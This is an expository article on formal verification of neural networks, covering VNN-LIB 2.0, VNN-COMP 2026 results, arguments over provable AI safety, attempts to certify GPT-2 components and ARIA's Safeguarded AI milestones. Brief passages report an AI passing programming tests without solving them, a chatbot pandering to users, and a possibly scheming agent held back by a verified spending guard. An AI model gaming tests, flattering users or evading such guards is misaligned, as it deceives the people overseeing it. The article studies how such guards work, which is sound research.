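Some requirements never get checked because the specification language cannot express them. Version 1.0 of VNN-LIB could describe only one network at a time, and it stated conditions one number at a time. Cordeiro and colleagues point out that, for a network with 792 inputs, a robustness property that takes one line of mathematics needs a couple of thousand lines in this format. The author also has to write the negation of the property, because the verifier searches for violations. To prove y ≤ 2.5, the author must ask for an input with y > 2.5. Without the negation, the verifier checks a different property.

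Version 1.0 had no formally defined syntax either. Each team wrote its own program for reading the files, and Ladner and colleagues report subtle differences in what the tools accepted. Version 2.0 has a formal grammar, types that describe the networks, and ready-made parsers for several programming languages.

The new format's most important feature for safety is that a property can mention several networks, or one network several times. A rule such as "moving the intruder closer must never lower the alarm score" compares two runs of the same network, and so does global robustness. A company that compresses a network for a small chip can ask whether the original and compressed versions always agree. Two ACAS Xu benchmarks in the 2026 competition use the new format. In one, whose name suggests a comparison of equivalent networks, α,β-CROWN proved 46 properties and falsified four. In the other,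 the monotonicity benchmark, four tools falsified every property. None of the original ten ACAS Xu properties expresses monotonicity.

The nonlinear conditions in version 2.0 suit physical requirements such as a stopping distance. A new benchmark on adaptive cruise control, in which a car keeps its distance from the one ahead, has 50 instances with such conditions. α,β-CROWN proved 34 and falsified 16, while Vibecheck and PyRAT each proved 32 and falsified 17. Since 34 + 17 is 51, one tool must have proved at least one instance that another falsified. No tool lost points, so the disputed counterexample presumably violated the requirement only within the rounding tolerance of 0.0001. A requirement for a real car should have a large enough margin that such a dispute cannot matter.

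The new standard also addresses how to define the network itself precisely. VNN-LIB files refer to networks in the ONNX format, whose documentation, according to Cordeiro and colleagues, defines some operations only informally or refers readers to other software. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (2026) introduces a "network theory", an abstract list of the minimum a network format must define for a specification about it to have an exact meaning. The language therefore doesn't depend on any particular version of ONNX. Someone still has to supply the definitions for the format in use, and these become part of the trusted base.

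The embedding gap remains because Version 2.0 can state more complicated conditions on a network's numerical inputs and outputs, but a person or a tool such as Vehicle still has to establish what those numbers mean.

### The dispute over specifications and world models

The ACAS Xu and drone benchmarks at least start from harms that engineers can describe in feet and seconds. Critics doubt that this method extends to the harms feared from advanced AI. They argue that deception and manipulation have no formal specification and that proofs about the physical world depend on models nobody can validate, so narrow proofs, even combined, can never show that a system is safe.

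Deception is hard to specify because nobody has a formula for "this reply manipulates the user". *The Singapore Consensus* describes related difficulties with simpler goals. A chatbot trained to produce answers that users approve of can learn to pander to their opinions, and a user can sometimes split a harmful task into individually harmless steps. It also cites an AI system that found ways to pass programming tests without solving the problems. A proof would not have helped, because the system met its specification.

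Defenders, who include Dalrymple and colleagues, the physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, reply that many hazards can be bounded at an interface, the point where an AI system's outputs take effect. For example, a small verified program between an AI agent and a bank account could let no more than €10,000 leave each day. Its specification would be one inequality, and the proof would hold whether the agent was honest, mistaken or scheming. The program would not stop the agent from persuading the account's owner to raise the limit.

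This reply works when the harm has to pass through a channel that a simple rule can guard. It fails for a chatbot that manipulates people, because the harm lies in the meaning of the text, and limiting message length or the number of recipients would not remove it. So the critics are right about deception as a property to prove, but they have not shown that every hazard from a deceptive system is impossible to rule out by proof.

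Andrew Dickson raises the objection about world models in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), arguing that physics, chemistry and biology lack anything like complete symbolic rules. Even with such rules, he adds, models and starting data accurate enough to derive strong guarantees about AI systems in the real world would be hard to obtain. He finds it puzzling that leading advocates of formal verification have mostly dismissed limitations that engineers have understood for decades.

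Defenders answer that a model can be incomplete as long as it is conservative. The cross-wind proof assumes a limit on how fast the wind can shift and needs no theory of weather. An engineer who doesn't know how slippery a road will be can assume braking of 3 metres per second squared, which gives a stopping distance of 67 metres instead of 40. The proof then holds on every road that allows at least that much braking, but cars must keep a longer gap.

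But the engineer can only be cautious about effects that somebody thought to include. The cross-wind model sets a limit on wind but none on ice or other cars. A limit is also much more useful if someone can measure whether it holds, as a wind gauge could on the road, because the system can then slow down or stop when the limit is exceeded. So the objection is strongest where nobody knows which quantities to limit.

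Biology may be such a field. In a critical talk, *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, argues that biological proposals would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology, since scientists don't yet know what much of the genetic material in the human body does. An interface rule could avoid the need for that knowledge. For example, programmers could prove that a DNA-making machine makes only sequences on an approved list. The proof would not establish that the listed sequences are harmless, and the machine would be useless for research on new ones.

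Narrow proofs add up to a proof about the whole system only if a theorem connects them. In the cross-wind example, a theorem combines the network's 1.25 metres with the 1.75 metres from the wind and the sensor, so a proof about three numbers becomes a proof about the whole journey. No such theorem connects the ten ACAS Xu properties to the absence of collisions, and proving an eleventh property would not supply one. Defenders of provable safety want to build large systems from small verified parts, and *The Singapore Consensus* lists this as a research direction, with the chain of proofs beginning at the hardware.

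Hatfield-Dodds broadly favours using AI to write verified software, but he says it is no substitute for work on AI safety. He considers it uncompetitive to build such software instead of generally capable AI. Verified software can also exist alongside a capable model, as in the bank example, but a proof about the software does not constrain the model's other behaviour.

Tegmark and Omohundro expect AI to remove much of the labour by finding proofs and translating informal requirements into formal ones. Recent results on AI-written proofs support the first expectation better than the second. In *VerusEval*, fewer than half of the programs that the verifier accepted had specifications that passed all the checks. AI could probably be more useful as a critic that searches for situations in which the formula is true and the harm still happens, because a person can judge one such situation much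 more easily than a whole specification.

The two sides disagree less about current methods than their rhetoric suggests. According to *The Singapore Consensus*, formal verification gives a complete guarantee under stated assumptions, but current methods cannot provide strong assurance about the behaviour of frontier systems. Tegmark helped coordinate its writing, and Dalrymple contributed to it.

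### An incompleteness argument from 2026

Hasan (2026) argues in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* that complete verification is mathematically impossible, because no fixed verifier can certify every safe behaviour once behaviours become complex enough, however much computing power it has.

The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a string x is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A million zeros have low complexity because a short program can print them, while a million random digits almost certainly need a program about as long as the digits themselves. Hasan encodes one action of an AI system as a string x containing the input, the output and the safety policy. P(x) means that the output complies with the policy. His theorem states that for any sound formal system there is a limit on n above which the system cannot prove "P(x) holds and K(x) is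 greater than n" for any x.

Suppose the formal system could prove K(x) > n for some specific x, with n = 1,000,000. Then a program could go through all possible proofs in order, stop at the first one that proves K(x) > n for some x, and print that x. This program needs a fixed amount of code, say 10,000 bits, plus a few dozen bits to write down n. It prints x and is far shorter than a million bits, so K(x) cannot be greater than a million. The formal system has proved something false, which contradicts the assumption that it is sound.

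The theorem is correct, but the conclusion about safety doesn't follow from it. The argument doesn't depend on P(x) and would work equally well if P(x) were replaced by "x is a string". The system can't prove that x is complex, a limit that Gregory Chaitin established in 1974, but a safety verifier only needs to prove P(x).

Suppose a policy says that an action complies if the first bit of its encoding is 0. Half of all strings comply, which satisfies Hasan's assumption that compliant behaviours are plentiful. Many of them are extremely complex, yet a verifier can certify each one by reading a single bit. A verifier can also certify every compliant action under any policy that a program can check in finite time for a given input and output, because running the check amounts to a proof. Hasan's examples, such as a minimum stopping distance, are normally of this kind.

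He recommends that each action carry its own proof of compliance. If some compliant actions had no proof in the formal system, they could not carry one, so his remedy works only where the supposed limit does not apply.

Such limits do exist for requirements about everything a program might ever do. For example, a program could check the even numbers above 2 in order and open a valve if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. The valve stays shut forever only if Goldbach's conjecture, posed in 1742 and still unproved, is true. Alan Turing's work in the 1930s implies that no method can settle such questions for all programs.

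However, a sponsor rarely needs a method that works for all programs. An operator can refuse to run any program without a proof, though this would exclude some harmless programs, perhaps including the one with the valve. An engineer who wants the valve to stay shut can write a simpler program whose proof is easy. The limit does not arise for ReLU networks with linear properties, because branch-and-bound can decide every instance given enough time.

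## Measuring the distance to frontier models

Deciding every instance may take too long for a large network, so the distance between today's verifiers and frontier models, the most capable AI systems of the day, is largely a matter of scale. People usually measure it in parameters. The largest network in VNN-COMP 2026 has 138 million parameters, while Mistral AI, a French company, reported in October 2026 that its model Mistral Large 4 has about 1.05 trillion, roughly 7,600 times as many. But how hard a network is to verify also depends on at least three other things, which are the number of undecided neurons, the size of the input set and the kinds of layer in the network.

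### Parameters, undecided neurons and input sets

In 2026, α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties in the VGGNet16 benchmark, whose network, VGG16, has 138 million parameters and about 13.6 million ReLUs. Most of the parameters are in different layers from most of the ReLUs. The first layer slides 64 small filters across the image, so it has only 1,792 parameters but 3.2 million ReLUs, one for each filter at each position. A later layer connects 25,088 values to 4,096 ReLUs and has about 103 million weights, three-quarters of the network's parameters. Extra weights make each bound slower to compute, but extra ReLUs can multiply the number of cases a verifier has to check.

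In the easiest VGG16 instances, few ReLUs can be undecided. Stanley Bak, who proposed the benchmark, included properties that let only one pixel change. That pixel affects nine positions in the first layer, or 576 of the 3.2 million ReLUs there. Its influence spreads in later layers but can reach at most about 420,000 ReLUs, or 3 per cent of the network. The rest have the same value for every permitted input, and the verifier can find these values by running the network once. Ladner and colleagues list the parameters, inputs and layer types of each benchmark but not the number of undecided neurons, so the list doesn't show how much harder the other VGG16 instances are.

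The size of the input set matters just as much. The slides *Neural Network Verification for Robustness of Malware Classifiers* (Johnson, 2024) give an example that also uses VGG16. The permitted images are an original photograph plus a fixed pattern of noise, multiplied by a number no larger than 2 × 10⁻⁸, so they all lie on one very short line. Even if the pattern changed a colour value by the full 255 steps, the multiplier would shrink the change to about five millionths of a step. A proof for this set covers a network with millions of neurons but provides almost no information about how the network behaves on other photographs.

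Johnson, whose group develops the verifier NNV, also measured how results change as the set grows. His team turned malware files into images and trained classifiers to recognise the malware family. For the largest classifier, widening the permitted change from 1/255 to 3/255 reduced the share of samples that NNV certified from 88 to 67 per cent and raised its average time from 85 to 710 seconds. The network was the same, so reporting only its size would not have shown this difference.

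The largest networks in VNN-COMP tend to have few inputs that can vary. One network in the TLL benchmark has 67 million parameters, but it has only two inputs and most of its weights are zero. An image generator in another benchmark has 68 million parameters and five inputs. The cersyve benchmark covers every state in a bounded region, but its networks have only 1,000 to 4,000 parameters.

### Why transformers are harder

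Frontier language models are transformers, which contain operations that are harder to bound than ReLUs. In an attention layer, each token draws information from other tokens. The layer scores each pair of tokens by multiplying numbers computed from one by numbers computed from the other, and the softmax function turns the scores into weights that add up to 1.

A verifier can make a ReLU linear with one split, but no amount of splitting makes a product of two varying quantities linear. For xy, with x and y both between 0 and 1, the tightest linear upper and lower bounds can miss the true value by 1/4. Halving both ranges reduces the largest error to 1/16 but creates four cases, and the error never reaches zero. The argument that branch-and-bound must eventually finish on ReLU networks therefore doesn't carry over to attention, which multiplies varying quantities. Enough splitting can still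 prove a property that holds with some margin.

The α,β-CROWN team simplified the two transformers in the ViT benchmark for this reason. They have two and three layers, three attention heads per layer, and between 68,000 and 76,000 parameters. The team also replaced layer normalisation with batch normalisation. Layer normalisation rescales each token's numbers by their own average and spread, so the verifier has to bound a division by a quantity that varies with the input. Batch normalisation uses fixed numbers after training, so it is linear.

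These transformers process very short sequences. One divides each 32 × 32 image into 4 patches and the other into 16, so an attention head compares at most a few hundred pairs. In a language model, where each token attends to itself and earlier tokens, a head compares about 50 million pairs for a prompt of 10,000 tokens. The simplified networks are also weak classifiers, getting 59.8 and 62.2 per cent of unmodified CIFAR-10 images right.

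| Network | Parameters | Input set | Layers | Result in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cersyve controllers | 1,000 to 4,000 | Every state in a bounded region with 2 to 6 dimensions | ReLU | All 12 instances solved |
| VGG16 | 138 million | Changes to between one and all 150,528 input values | Convolution, ReLU, max pooling | All 18 instances proved |
| ViT | 68,000 to 76,000 | Changes of up to 1/255 to each of 3,072 values | Attention, softmax, batch normalisation | 123 of 200 proved by α,β-CROWN; ACT's claim of 200 unconfirmed |
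| Mistral Large 4 | About 1.05 trillion | All the prompts that users might write | Transformer | Not in the contest |

The gap to Mistral Large 4 is a factor of about 14 million when measured from the ViT networks, instead of 7,600. Both figures are incomplete, but the larger one at least compares transformers with transformers. It still leaves out the difference between changing a picture by 1/255 and allowing any prompt.

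### The claim of tenfold growth each year

According to Johnson's slides, the largest networks that verifiers can handle have grown about tenfold a year since around 2017, to "hundreds of millions of neurons". If that rate continued, verifiers would close the 7,600-fold gap in about four years and the 14-million-fold gap in about seven.

The figure of hundreds of millions appears to refer to parameters. VGG16, the largest network in the contest, has 138 million parameters but a tenth as many neurons. Reluplex verified networks of 300 neurons in 2017. Bak's slides, *Geometric Path Enumeration Methods for Verifying ReLU Neural Networks*, cite a 2020 paper that analysed VGG16. The number of neurons therefore grew about 45,000-fold in three years, much faster than tenfold a year. But VGG16 was still the largest network in the 2026 contest, so by this measure there has been no growth since 2020.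 The average from 2017 to 2026 is a factor of about 3.3 a year.

Progress since 2020 has taken forms that a count of neurons doesn't measure. Some of the VGG16 properties that α,β-CROWN proved in 2026 let all 150,528 input values vary separately, whereas the example in Johnson's slides varies one number. The ViT benchmark has contained the same two small transformers since 2023, so the contest provides no evidence that verifiers can now handle larger ones.

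Johnson treats the number of neurons as only part of the problem. His list of open problems also includes the volume of the input set and support for different layer types. He advises designers who want proofs to use mostly ReLUs and keep the number of ReLU layers small, advice that would exclude every current frontier model.

### Compact proofs for a small transformer

Gross and colleagues (2024) tried to shorten proofs about neural networks by using mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out which computations a trained network performs. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, they studied transformers that read a list of K numbers and output the largest, and proved lower bounds on the models' accuracy over all possible lists.

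In a simplified version, the list has four numbers, each between 0 and 63, and the network gives each number a fixed score and outputs the one with the highest score. The direct proof runs the network on all 64⁴, or 16.8 million, lists. This gives the exact accuracy but becomes impractical for longer lists, since there are about 10¹⁸ lists of ten numbers.

Someone who knows the mechanism can write a much shorter proof. The network is right whenever the largest number in the list has a higher score than every smaller number. Checking this for each pair of numbers takes 2,016 comparisons, however long the list is. Suppose the only comparison that fails is between 39 and 40, because 39 has the higher score. The short proof can then count all 265,761 lists whose largest number is 40 as errors and still establish an accuracy of at least 98.4 per cent.

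In fact, the network fails only on lists that also contain 39. There are 19,202 of these, so its true accuracy is 99.9 per cent. A proof that also records which smaller number caused the failure can recover this figure, but takes more work. Shorter proofs discard information, so their bounds tend to be looser. Understanding the network better improves this tradeoff, because the prover then knows which information is safe to ignore.

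In a real transformer, attention mixes the numbers instead of selecting one, and the learned mechanism only approximates the one that researchers describe. A proof has to account for the difference. Gross and colleagues call the parts with no understood pattern "structureless errors". To stay sound, a short proof assumes that all of these errors are as harmful as possible at the same time, so their total can make the bound too loose to be useful. Gross and colleagues identify this accumulation as a key obstacle and suggest that researchers might have to settle for heuristic guarantees about typical cases.

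Their transformers had one layer, no layer normalisation and none of the feed-forward blocks that hold a large share of a language model's parameters. The researchers could not substantially shorten the part of the proof about what an attended token contributes to the output. The proofs also did not yield new qualitative insights into the networks. But the method can test explanations, since a false account of a network will usually produce a poor bound. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) discusses this use and cites later work by Wu and others (2024) and Jaburi and others (2025).

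An accuracy bound also guarantees something different from the robustness properties in VNN-COMP. The short proof above allows failures on up to 1.6 per cent of lists. With a safety property, an attacker could look for those inputs.

### Proofs about GPT-2

Two papers from September 2026 apply verification to pretrained language models. Both focus on GPT-2, a family of models that OpenAI released in 2019. The smallest has 124 million parameters in 12 layers. Neither paper proves that GPT-2's output is safe.

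A language model first converts each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) let every number in every embedding vary slightly, and tried to prove that an attention head keeps giving its largest weight to the same token. Their method keeps the sum of the attention weights fixed at 1 instead of treating each weight's range separately. Suppose that one weight is between 0.5 and 0.7, a second between 0.3 and 0.5, and a third between 0.2 and 0.4. From the ranges alone, the first two could both be 0.5, but the third would then have to be 0, which is outside its range. With the sum fixed, the second weight is always at least 0.2 below the first.

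Earlier researchers had found two heads in GPT-2's first layer that attend from the second occurrence of a repeated name back to the first. Zhang and colleagues tested both on 60 sentences with repeated names. With input changes of up to 0.0005, they certified one head on all 60 sentences and the other on only one. The second head behaved as described on 36 of the unmodified sentences, so ordinary inspection would have missed most of this difference. At 0.001 the first head was still certified on 95 per cent of sentences, but at 0.002 it failed too.

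The certificates cover embedding changes of 0.001 to 0.002, which by the team's own calibration is 3 to 7 per cent of the distance to the nearest other token. An attacker who types a different word moves the embedding at least 14 times further than any of them allows. Each certificate therefore covers a mechanism's stability around one sentence only.

The results for the first layer follow from exact formulas. For deeper layers, the method approximates everything before them by a linear function and needs a bound on the error. Zhang and colleagues have a strict formula for that bound, but in practice they use a tighter estimate from samples, multiplied by a safety factor of 2 for GPT-2. They found no counterexample in 450 tests and describe all their results as sound. By VNN-COMP's definition of soundness, though, a result that depends on a sampled error is an estimate with a safety margin,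 and a sponsor should not count it as a proof. On GPT-2 medium, which has 355 million parameters, the method certified 41.1 per cent of cases, while attacks failed in 90.9 per cent, and it took about 45 minutes per sample.

Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, studied a different property. Researchers often interpret a language model through a stand-in network whose neurons, called features, are easier to label. A sparse autoencoder learns to reproduce a layer's activations from a small number of active features, and a transcoder learns to imitate a layer's feed-forward block. A safety auditor could refuse a request when a feature labeled "pathogen" is active. In Ladner and Althoff's example, a paraphrase of a request about culturing a pathogen activates features for workplace culture instead.

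A verifier bounded the largest difference between the stand-in and the original over a region of activations. The difference was substantial at every layer of GPT-2 and grew in later layers. Attacks also found growing differences, so looseness in the verifier does not explain the growth. Training the stand-in with the verifier's bounds as part of the loss cut the proved limit on the difference by about 90 per cent for an autoencoder at layer 6. Even then, the verifier could prove for only two or three of the top 20 features that they remained active under paraphrasing.

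These proofs cover at most about 4 per cent of GPT-2's parameters, so they do not verify the whole model. The check on an autoencoder compares its output with its own input, so the proof includes none of GPT-2's 124 million parameters. GPT-2 affects the result only because the researchers obtained the region by running the model on paraphrases. The check on a transcoder includes one feed-forward block, with about 4.7 million parameters. A parameter count can therefore exaggerate the size of what was verified, since the network named in a paper's title may be much larger than the network in the proof.

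Ladner and Althoff could not calculate which activations a set of prompts can produce at a given layer because, they write, verifiers "do not scale yet to the full model". Instead, they enclosed the activations they had observed. An unobserved paraphrase could produce activations outside that region, and the proof would not cover it.

### Whether verification will reach frontier systems

People who expect scaling to continue can point out that some present limits are engineering problems. In *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) identify the memory of a single GPU as a practical limit, because standard programs keep all the weights and bounding coefficients on one device. They adapt two techniques from the training of large models to spread the computation over several GPUs. For the 4,096-neuron layer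 of VGG16, tracing upper bounds back to every input value takes about 617 million coefficients, or 2.5 gigabytes. At four bytes each, the weights of Mistral Large 4 would take 4.2 terabytes and fill 175 of the GPUs that most VNN-COMP entrants used. That much hardware is expensive but not unusual for the companies that train such models.

A second argument is that a large model can be verified in parts. Ladner and Althoff propose verifying each block of a transformer separately. Suppose one proof shows that the first block maps every activation in box A into box B, and another shows that the second block maps everything in B into box C. Together, the proofs cover both blocks, and the chain can be extended in the same way to the end of the model. The number of verification questions would grow in proportion to the number of blocks instead of exponentially with the number of neurons.

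The difficulty is making the boxes fit. At layer 6 of GPT-2, the box that Ladner and Althoff can verify is about five times too small. They suggest using more computing time, enlarging the next block's box, or retraining the blocks to be more stable. If each block widened its box by half, the last box in a 12-block model would be 130 times as wide as the first, and in a 100-block model about 4 × 10¹⁷ times. A chain through a deep model therefore requires blocks that barely widen the box, which extra GPUs don't provide.

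Retraining might help, but so far it has reduced accuracy. Image classifiers trained for certification are much less accurate than ordinary ones, and the ViT networks, which have simpler layers and robust training, get only about 60 per cent of images right. A company that gave up a comparable share of its model's ability would probably lose its customers to a rival that didn't. A law or an industry agreement could weaken this commercial objection.

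A more basic problem is that the model may not have the properties to be verified. When Ladner and Althoff replaced one word of a sentence with a synonym, GPT-2's predicted next word changed in 21 per cent of cases. No verifier can prove robustness in those cases. Some of the changed predictions were presumably harmless, and a better specification would allow them. But specifying which output changes are harmless is still an unsolved problem for frontier models.

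The number of possible prompts does not by itself make a language model infeasible to verify. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens there are about 10⁹⁰ prompts of 20 tokens, which is no more than the number of combinations of active and inactive neurons in a single ACAS Xu network. Verifiers handle that network easily because their bounds rule out most of the combinations. Bounds on a language model would have to be tight enough to do the same, and the evidence so far is discouraging. Errors in compact proofs accumulated even in a single layer, and the certificates for GPT-2's attention heads fail for input changes much smaller than one word.

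Whole-model proofs for frontier systems therefore look unlikely with current methods, even if the available hardware grows quickly. The most direct way to prove the sceptics wrong would be a strict proof through all 12 blocks of GPT-2 that covers at least one synonym substitution. Partial proofs could be useful sooner. If a verified stand-in matched the model closely at every layer, an auditor could trust its features. Ladner and Althoff warn that this would still not be enough if the stand-in had no feature for the danger in question.

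## Writing a verification milestone that can be judged

Proofs about whole frontier models look unlikely for now, so a sponsor has to fund something narrower and decide in advance what would count as success. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has been doing this since 2024 with Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme, and has published its goals, calls for proposals and reasons for changing course.

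### How ARIA's goals changed

David Dalrymple, the first author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, designed the programme. His *Safeguarded AI* (2024) proposes a "gatekeeper", an AI system that helps people model a task mathematically and lets another AI system act only if a proof shows that its risk of causing harm is below an agreed limit. Dalrymple picked three claims that sceptics make about this idea and chose a demonstration that would refute each one.

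| Sceptical claim | Demonstration that would refute it |
|---|---|
| Nobody can formally specify what safety means in the real world | A tool that lets experts who are not mathematicians write models and specifications of their own systems |
| Training a provably safe system would not be economically competitive | A simulated controller with proven limits on its risk that outperforms uncertified ones and copes better with adverse events |
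| Nobody would use such systems | An organisation that keeps one running in production |

These are good milestones because each demonstration could fail and the controller has to beat an ordinary one. Dalrymple also wanted problems in a range of sizes, from nearly trivial to larger than anyone can handle today. The application teams would write the specifications. According to a notice on Find a Tender, the UK government's procurement site, those specifications would serve as the benchmark for the whole programme, so the machine-learning team would not have set its own test.

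ARIA offered up to £3.5 million for the first year of work on theory, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *Safeguarded AI*. It offered another £14.2 million for software and user interfaces, with a decision after 12 months on whether to continue, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*. The largest award, £18 million, would have gone to a single non-profit organisation for machine learning. ARIA paid up to five teams to spend three and a half months writing proposals for that award, according to the funding page for ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*.

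ARIA cancelled that award in November 2025. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that frontier models had improved faster than he expected, so many of the capabilities he wanted to pay for would probably arrive anyway. He thought it more likely than not that no team would have won. ARIA later also dropped the second phase of its work on physical systems such as energy networks. According to the programme page for ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, this was because AI progress had falsified the hypothesis that high-risk models might not become openly available.

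Nora Ammann then replaced Dalrymple as director and published a new thesis in May 2026. In *Safeguarded AI*, she moves the £18 million to software tools, makes cybersecurity the first application, and says that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. These decisions may well have been right, but ARIA never ran its planned tests of whether a certified controller can beat an ordinary one and whether anybody would keep using the certified one. The programme therefore has no evidence yet against two of the three sceptical claims.

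ARIA's call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), offers £20 million, mostly for teams that build security software with machine-checked proofs. Each team works in eight-week cycles. It builds and verifies for six weeks, an independent "red team" tries to break the result for one week, and in the last week the original team reviews the attacks and chooses its next target. The red team can watch the work throughout. Teams must publish their specifications and proofs. ARIA has since funded eight projects, whose targets include software to contain AI agents.

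ARIA cites HACMS, an earlier DARPA programme, as a precedent for this kind of test. Its formally verified control systems for vehicles, including a helicopter with people on board, withstood intense red-teaming. But proofs about code address only part of the problem. ARIA estimates that attacks on code alone, without phishing or tampering with suppliers, account for 30 to 40 per cent of the cost of cyberattacks.

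Independent attackers and published proofs make the 2026 results easier to check than most. Judging whether a project has succeeded will be harder, because ARIA lists nine considerations, such as the realism of the threat model and the credibility of the path to adoption, but sets no pass mark for any of them. Changing targets every eight weeks keeps them current, but it also lets a struggling team propose an easier one. ARIA's staff must approve each target, so much depends on their judgement.

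### Grading the kind of guarantee

Dalrymple and colleagues offer another way to mark progress. They grade world models from 0 to 5, specifications from 0 to 7 and verifiers from 0 to 10, according to how much safety each approach would give if it worked.

| Scale | Lowest level | An intermediate level | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | 0: none, with assumptions hidden in the training data | 3: cause-and-effect models that human experts have fully audited | 5: none, because the specification holds in every possible world |
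| Specification | 0: none | 3: hand-written, for limited properties that are fairly easy to formalise | 7: everything that humans might want, in all contexts |
| Verifier | 0: no quantitative guarantee | 4: an automated search for inputs that make the system fail | 10: a sound bound on the probability of failure, with a proof short enough for people to read |

Dalrymple and colleagues count only verifiers at Levels 8 to 10 as giving strong guarantees. At Level 8, the verifier can calculate how much of the system's behaviour it has not yet covered. At Level 9, it gives a sound bound on the probability of failure, and may do so by proving that the probability is zero. They consider Level 9 enough for formal proofs, since people need to understand only the program that checks the proof, which can be a few hundred lines long.

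A proposer who uses the scales must describe all three parts of a guarantee. For example, a sound proof of an ACAS Xu property combines a Level 9 verifier with a Level 3 specification. A project could promise to raise the specification to Level 5, where AI writes the parts and people audit all of them.

The grades work less well for measuring how much a project has achieved. A proof about a five-input network and one about a frontier model would both be Level 9. The world-model scale also has "no world model" at both ends. The ACAS Xu properties mention only the network's inputs and outputs, so one reviewer could grade them 0 and another 5. A milestone that uses these grades therefore also has to name the system and set a pass mark.

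### What aviation authorities ask for

Aviation regulators already accept some proofs as evidence. DO-333, a 2011 supplement to the software standard DO-178C, allows formal analysis to replace some tests. The applicant has to use a notation with an exact mathematical meaning, justify that the method is sound, and state and justify every assumption, including those about the computer. Some tests on the real hardware are still required.

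The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has been working on how to apply this approach to neural networks. In 2023 it published *Formal Methods use for Learning Assurance* with Collins Aerospace. The report's example is a network that estimates the remaining life of a mechanical part, the same kind that Collins contributed to VNN-COMP. One property it covers is stability, meaning that a small change in a sensor reading changes the estimate only slightly. EASA's guidance on machine learning also distinguishes the trained network from the version installed on the aircraft and asks for evidence about both. A competition ranking would not show that a network is stable or provide the evidence required for either version.

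### Building a milestone for a grid battery

Suppose a sponsor starts with the goal "finish in the top three of VNN-COMP" or "verify 3,000 properties". Two people with an AI coding assistant can reach the top three, as Vibecheck showed. Two tools have already met the second goal, if refuted properties count, as they do in the organisers' table of "instances verified". The sponsor can improve the goal one requirement at a time. All the numbers in this example and the next one are invented for illustration.

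The sponsor first names a system, such as a neural network that controls a battery beside a power line feeding a town. Once a second, the network uses 12 inputs, including the town's demand and the price of electricity, to choose a power level between charging at 20 megawatts (MW) and supplying 20 MW. The network runs in 8-bit arithmetic, and the milestone must cover that version, not a simplified network or one with exact arithmetic. Its 256 possible outputs are about 0.16 MW apart, so rounding the output can shift it by up to 0.08 MW and break a property that holds by a smaller margin. Covering the 8-bit version rules out many existing tools, which reason about real numbers, and requires the battery's operator to share the network. The sponsor should also check that a proof is necessary. With two 8-bit inputs, anyone could test all 65,536 combinations, but 12 inputs have about 8 × 10²⁸,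 which is too many to test.

One property that prevents an accident then replaces the 3,000. The line fails if it carries more than 100 MW. Demand can rise by at most 2 MW before the next command, and the meter can be off by 1 MW, so a reading of r means that demand could reach r + 3. The line carries the demand minus the battery's output, so

output ≥ r − 97

must hold for every reading up to 117 MW. This excludes a long list of proofs that, say, a small change in price hardly affects the output, none of which would protect the line. It costs engineers' time, because somebody has to check the 2 MW and the 1 MW and make sure that the battery is charged when the town needs it. Above 117 MW even full output is not enough, so the town needs another safeguard.

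The milestone also needs held-out instances, because the operator retrains the network as demand changes and a method that works only on today's network is of little use. An independent group trains eight networks, publishes three for development and keeps five secret until the teams have submitted their tools. This prevents teams from succeeding by tuning their tools to familiar networks. The group has to be paid, and with only five secret networks, luck could still decide a close result.

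The sponsor also allows each network 24 hours on one specified machine, so teams can't succeed just by using more hardware. This limit can penalise a slow method that might later become fast, so teams could report a second result without the limit, as long as it doesn't count towards the milestone.

A network that always supplies 20 MW would pass every test so far but soon drain the battery, so the milestone needs a baseline. The baseline is the operator's current controller, a few lines of ordinary code that supply at least r − 97 and otherwise buy and sell power at fixed hours. The network has to earn 10 per cent more than this controller on a recorded year of prices and demand. The sponsor may find from this comparison that the current controller is good enough.

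One extra code statement could raise the network's output to r − 97 whenever it falls below that value, which would guarantee the property without a neural-network verifier. Dalrymple describes a more general version, in which a program checks each action just before it happens and switches to a backup controller if the check fails. The extra statement is enough for a sponsor who only wants to protect this line. The milestone makes sense as a test of methods for harder requirements, such as keeping enough charge for a peak several hours away, which may have no such simple guard.

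An independent proof check rules out false proofs caused by bugs in the verifier, but each team has to supply a file that a program written by someone else can check. Few verifiers can produce such a file, so the requirement may discourage good teams from entering.

For the vacuity test, the independent group makes two broken copies of each held-out network, lowering the output until at least one possible reading breaks the limit. If a tool "proves" the property for a broken copy, something is wrong, perhaps because somebody entered the range in the wrong units and it contains no reading the meter can produce. The test could take 240 machine-hours, compared with 120 for the five real networks.

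Finally, the sponsor defines success and failure in writing, so that the team can't choose the most flattering figure afterwards. The project succeeds if at least four of the five held-out networks meet both the safety and the income requirement and nobody finds a false proof. Otherwise it fails. Researchers may avoid ambitious methods for fear of a public failure. ARIA's experience suggests adding a third outcome: if a company releases a tool that already does the job, the sponsor should be able to stop the project and record the question as untested.

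### Judging the battery result

Suppose the best team reports the following results, and the independent checker accepts all its proofs.

| Held-out network | Verifier's answer | Machine time | Income compared with the current controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Proved | 3 hours | +14% |
| 2 | Proved | 9 hours | +12% |
| 3 | Proved | 21 hours | +11% |
| 4 | Refuted | 1 hour | +18% |
| 5 | Proved | 16 hours | +4% |

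The project fails because only the first three networks are both safe and profitable enough. Yet five decisive answers out of five would be a perfect result in VNN-COMP, and a press release could truthfully report that the team had verified four of the five networks.

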